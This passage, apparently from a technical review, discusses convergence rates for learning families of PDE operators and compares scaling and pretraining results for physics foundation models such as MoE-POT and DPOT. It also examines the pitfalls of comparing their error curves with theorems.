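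(log n_α / log log n_α)^(−1/d).

This is the same slow rate as DeepONet's for a single operator, except that the number of operators replaces the number of samples. The first paper's rate was even slower. For d = 2, the number of operators needed to halve its bound from the value at ten thousand operators has about 4 × 10^17 digits.

The hard family F(α)φ shows that a better proof could not remove this dependence on n_α. Each operator in the family gives the same output for every input, so exact data from n_α operators contain only n_α values of F, however large n_u is. The earlier limits for exact data then apply with n_α in place of n, and no method can guarantee a power law in n_α for all Lipschitz families.

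The number of inputs never limits the rate because the sampling scheme draws new inputs for every operator. If we drew n_u inputs and applied many operators to each, Weihs and Schaeffer expect n_u to limit the rate. For a fixed number of noise-free solver runs, the error bound is therefore lowest when every run uses a new operator and a new input. Ten thousand runs that cover 100 operators with 100 inputs each have the same bound as 100 runs that each use a different operator.

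This is too pessimistic for families that vary in only a few numbers. If the operator is described by *a* numbers and the input by *b* numbers, the earlier argument for inputs with *b* coefficients suggests an error of *n*^(−1/(2+*a*+*b*+*d*₂)) for *n* independent pairs of operator and input. With *b* = 10 and a two-dimensional output domain (*d*₂ = 2), letting the viscosity vary raises *a* from 0 to 1 and changes the exponent only from −1/14 to −1/15.

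### Pretraining and model size

*Towards Foundation Models for Scientific Machine Learning* by Subramanian and colleagues (2023) studied scaling and transfer in an early attempt to train one network on several equations, all of them steady-state. Subedi and Tewari present this approach as a remedy for scarce data. The network is pretrained on diverse equations, then fine-tuned (trained further) on the equation of interest.

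Many later models predict how a system changes over time. They often receive no description α of the equation and have to infer it from a few past frames of the solution, a setting the MNO theorems do not cover.

*Mixture-of-Experts Operator Transformer for Large-Scale PDE Pre-Training* (Wang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-POT, a model trained on six datasets with 21,800 simulations in total. It predicts the next frame from the previous ten. Each block contains a Fourier layer followed by 18 small networks called experts. Two experts are always active, and a router picks four of the other 16 for each input. The three versions have 30, 166 and 489 million parameters, of which 17, 90 and 288 million are active in each prediction.

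The table gives relative errors on new simulations from the same six datasets. The last column shows the error of the best of six small architectures, which have 0.5 to 25 million parameters and were trained on each dataset separately.

| Dataset | 30M | 166M | 489M | 489M, fine-tuned | Best small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, viscosity 10^(−5) | 0.0682 | 0.0552 | 0.0528 | 0.0351 | 0.156 |
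| Navier–Stokes, viscosity 10^(−3) | 0.00768 | 0.00583 | 0.00570 | 0.00388 | 0.00319 |
| Compressible flow | 0.0105 | 0.00959 | 0.00914 | 0.00744 | 0.161 |
| Shallow water | 0.00640 | 0.00289 | 0.00299 | 0.00193 | 0.00199 |
| Diffusion–reaction | 0.0411 | 0.0342 | 0.0300 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| Flow around obstacles and in channels | 0.00529 | 0.00448 | 0.00513 | 0.00398 | 0.00444 |

Wang and colleagues describe the decrease in error with model size as approximately a scaling law, but the error barely falls between the last two sizes. Averaging the logarithms of the six errors gives an exponent in P of 0.17 between the first two sizes and 0.01 between the last two, where two of the six errors rise.

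The paper also reports diminishing returns for DPOT, an earlier model in which all parameters are always active, but its results do not show this on average. For the steps between DPOT models with 7.5, 31, 122 and 493 million parameters, the same calculation gives exponents of 0.17, 0.10 and 0.21. The last step halved the error on compressible flow but slightly raised one Navier–Stokes error.

Results were also mixed in a broader comparison. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of five pretrained architectures, including DPOT, and tested them on eight equations. The largest version was the most accurate in 23 of the 40 combinations of architecture and equation, but the error fell with each increase in size in only 18. A quarter of the medium and large models did worse than the small one. Most of the test conditions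 differed from those in training, so the results don't separate accuracy from robustness.

Pretraining increased the error in 15 of the 40 combinations, compared with a network of the same size trained from scratch. It increased the error by 2.3 percent on average, but only because one architecture's error tripled on an equation that was very easy for most of the models. Without that case, pretraining reduced the error by about 3 percent on average.

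The effect of adding parameters also depends on the architecture. *Geometry Meets Physics* (2026) reports that, on simulated airflow around cars, a model called SMART improved steadily as it grew from 11 to 79 million parameters, while another, Erwin, tended to overfit as it grew from 2 to 30 million.

### Adding simulations and equations

Fine-tuning experiments show most clearly how error falls as the number of samples grows. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 166-million-parameter MoE-POT on Navier–Stokes flow with viscosity 10^(−4), which lies between the two viscosities used in pretraining. The error fell from 0.20 with 16 simulations to 0.016 with 2,000, an exponent of 0.52, compared with 0.47 for DPOT. On a wave problem unlike the pretraining data, the exponents between 16 and 128 simulations were 0.43 for MoE-POT and 0.37 for DPOT. These exponents are close to the Monte Carlo rate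 and to those for single smooth equations.

Pretraining therefore seems to have lowered the error without making it fall much faster than usual as simulations were added. MoE-POT had an error of 0.048 when trained from scratch on all 2,000 simulations at the intermediate viscosity. We estimate by interpolation that the pretrained model needed about 330 simulations, a sixth as many, to match that. Without a full curve for training from scratch, we cannot tell whether this ratio would hold with more data.

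*MORPH* (2025) found a similar saving on a one-dimensional diffusion–reaction problem, where a pretrained model did better with a quarter of the simulations than a separately trained model with all of them. The losses of a 30-million-parameter MORPH model also fell steadily as the pretraining set grew. But that comparison covers the first ten epochs, so training on the larger datasets probably also took more steps.

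Adding new kinds of equation to the training data can increase a model's error. In a preliminary test by Wang and colleagues, training one FNO on several versions of the same fluid equation raised its average error by 80 percent compared with separate training. Training it on three unrelated equations raised the error by up to 5,000 percent.

Wang and colleagues then pretrained MoE-POT and DPOT on 6, 10 and 12 datasets and tested them on the original six. The added datasets were all fluid problems, three of them compressible flows. DPOT's error on the original compressible flow dataset fell by 47 percent, but its error on diffusion–reaction nearly doubled. MoE-POT's error fell by 35 percent on the compressible flow and rose by 12 percent on diffusion–reaction. MoE-POT's experts may have reduced interference between equations, as the researchers argue. However, every dataset had an equal chance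 of supplying a training example, so the share of diffusion–reaction examples fell from a sixth to a twelfth. The experiment does not separate the effect of this smaller share from that of interference.

These experiments used six or twelve datasets, far too few to measure a rate in n_α. *Foundation Inference Models for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) trains four networks to infer an equation from observed solutions, varying the number of random ordinary differential equations from 10,000 to 200,000. Accuracy improved with diminishing returns, and about 100,000 equations were enough for strong results. But all four networks had only about 1.3 million parameters and ten hours of training on one graphics processor, and either limit could have caused the plateau.

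### Why these curves are hard to compare with theorems

The theorems assume independent training examples, but successive frames of a simulation are strongly correlated. If the correlation between two frames is multiplied by 0.9 for each time step between them, an average over 100 successive frames is about as precise as an average over six independent ones.

Published dataset sizes can be much larger than the number of separate simulations. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) lists 178,304 training trajectories for a shear flow and 278,600 for heat-driven convection. Both numbers are multiples of the prime number 199, and a 200-frame simulation contains 199 pairs of consecutive frames, so the paper is probably counting pairs. In that case, the datasets contain only 896 and 1,400 separate simulations.

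Correlation between frames from the same simulation does not necessarily change the measured exponent. If every simulation contributes the same number of frames, the number of frames is proportional to the number of simulations, so the error has the same slope against either one on a log-log plot. The slope becomes too shallow if the dataset grows mainly by taking more closely spaced frames from the same simulations.

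Dependent samples can also be better than independent ones if the experimenter chooses them well. Subedi and Tewari question whether theory should assume independent samples, since a solver can provide the output for any input. They cite their own result that, for linear operators, well-chosen inputs can give faster convergence rates than any method can achieve with independent samples.

A convergence rate describes how error changes as n grows and the distribution stays fixed, but adding a dataset changes the distribution and often the test set. Even with a fixed test set, an average can hide changes on individual equations. MoE-POT's mean error over the six original datasets was 0.0187 after pretraining on 6 datasets and 0.0185 after pretraining on 12, although its errors on individual equations changed by large amounts.

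Changing the mix of simulations can also change the error without adding data. Chu and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed but changed it from mostly simple simulations to mostly complex ones. The average error under the conditions seen in training fell 7 percent, from 0.240 to 0.224. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling the data would have the same effect. If harder simulations were added as n grew, the scaling curve would show both gains as an effect of n.

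Even adding more simulations of the same equations requires choosing how often to sample each dataset. The eight datasets in *Small Models, Strong Priors* differ up to 66-fold in size, measured in tokens (the small patches into which the model divides its input). Sampling in proportion to size draws from the largest dataset 66 times as often as from the smallest. Sampling all datasets equally repeats each example in the smallest 66 times as often as each example in the largest. If only one dataset grows, the first method changes each dataset's share of the training samples, while the second changes how often the examples in the growing dataset are repeated.

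### Small data and small models

In 2025, Subedi and Tewari wrote that most work on operator learning used little data and models much smaller than those for language and images. They said this was because every training example requires an expensive solver run or experiment, and because DeepONets and FNOs do not scale as efficiently as transformers.

This is now only partly true of model size. *Geometry Meets Physics* (October 2026) reports that most models for irregular meshes still have 1 to 5 million parameters, but those for regular grids often have several million and sometimes billions.

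The evidence on FNOs is also mixed. A standard FNO with 150 million parameters failed on two of the six MoE-POT datasets, with relative errors above 20. But MoE-POT and DPOT, which also use Fourier layers, trained successfully with nearly 500 million parameters, so Fourier layers themselves do not prevent scaling.

Data remain scarce in many of these studies. The largest MoE-POT has more than 22,000 parameters for every simulation in its pretraining set. Weather is an exception, because there are long records of a single physical system. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) fitted power laws in both data and parameters for five models, using datasets of 15 and 30 terabytes. At 15 terabytes, Pangu gained less from extra parameters than the other four. With more data, the exponents in P stayed the same or rose, as expected if estimation error had been flattening the curves.

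On two of the six MoE-POT datasets, small networks with 1.1 and 1.8 million parameters, each trained on a single dataset, had lower errors than every fine-tuned version of MoE-POT. On compressible flow, however, the best small network's error was about 22 times that of the largest fine-tuned MoE-POT.
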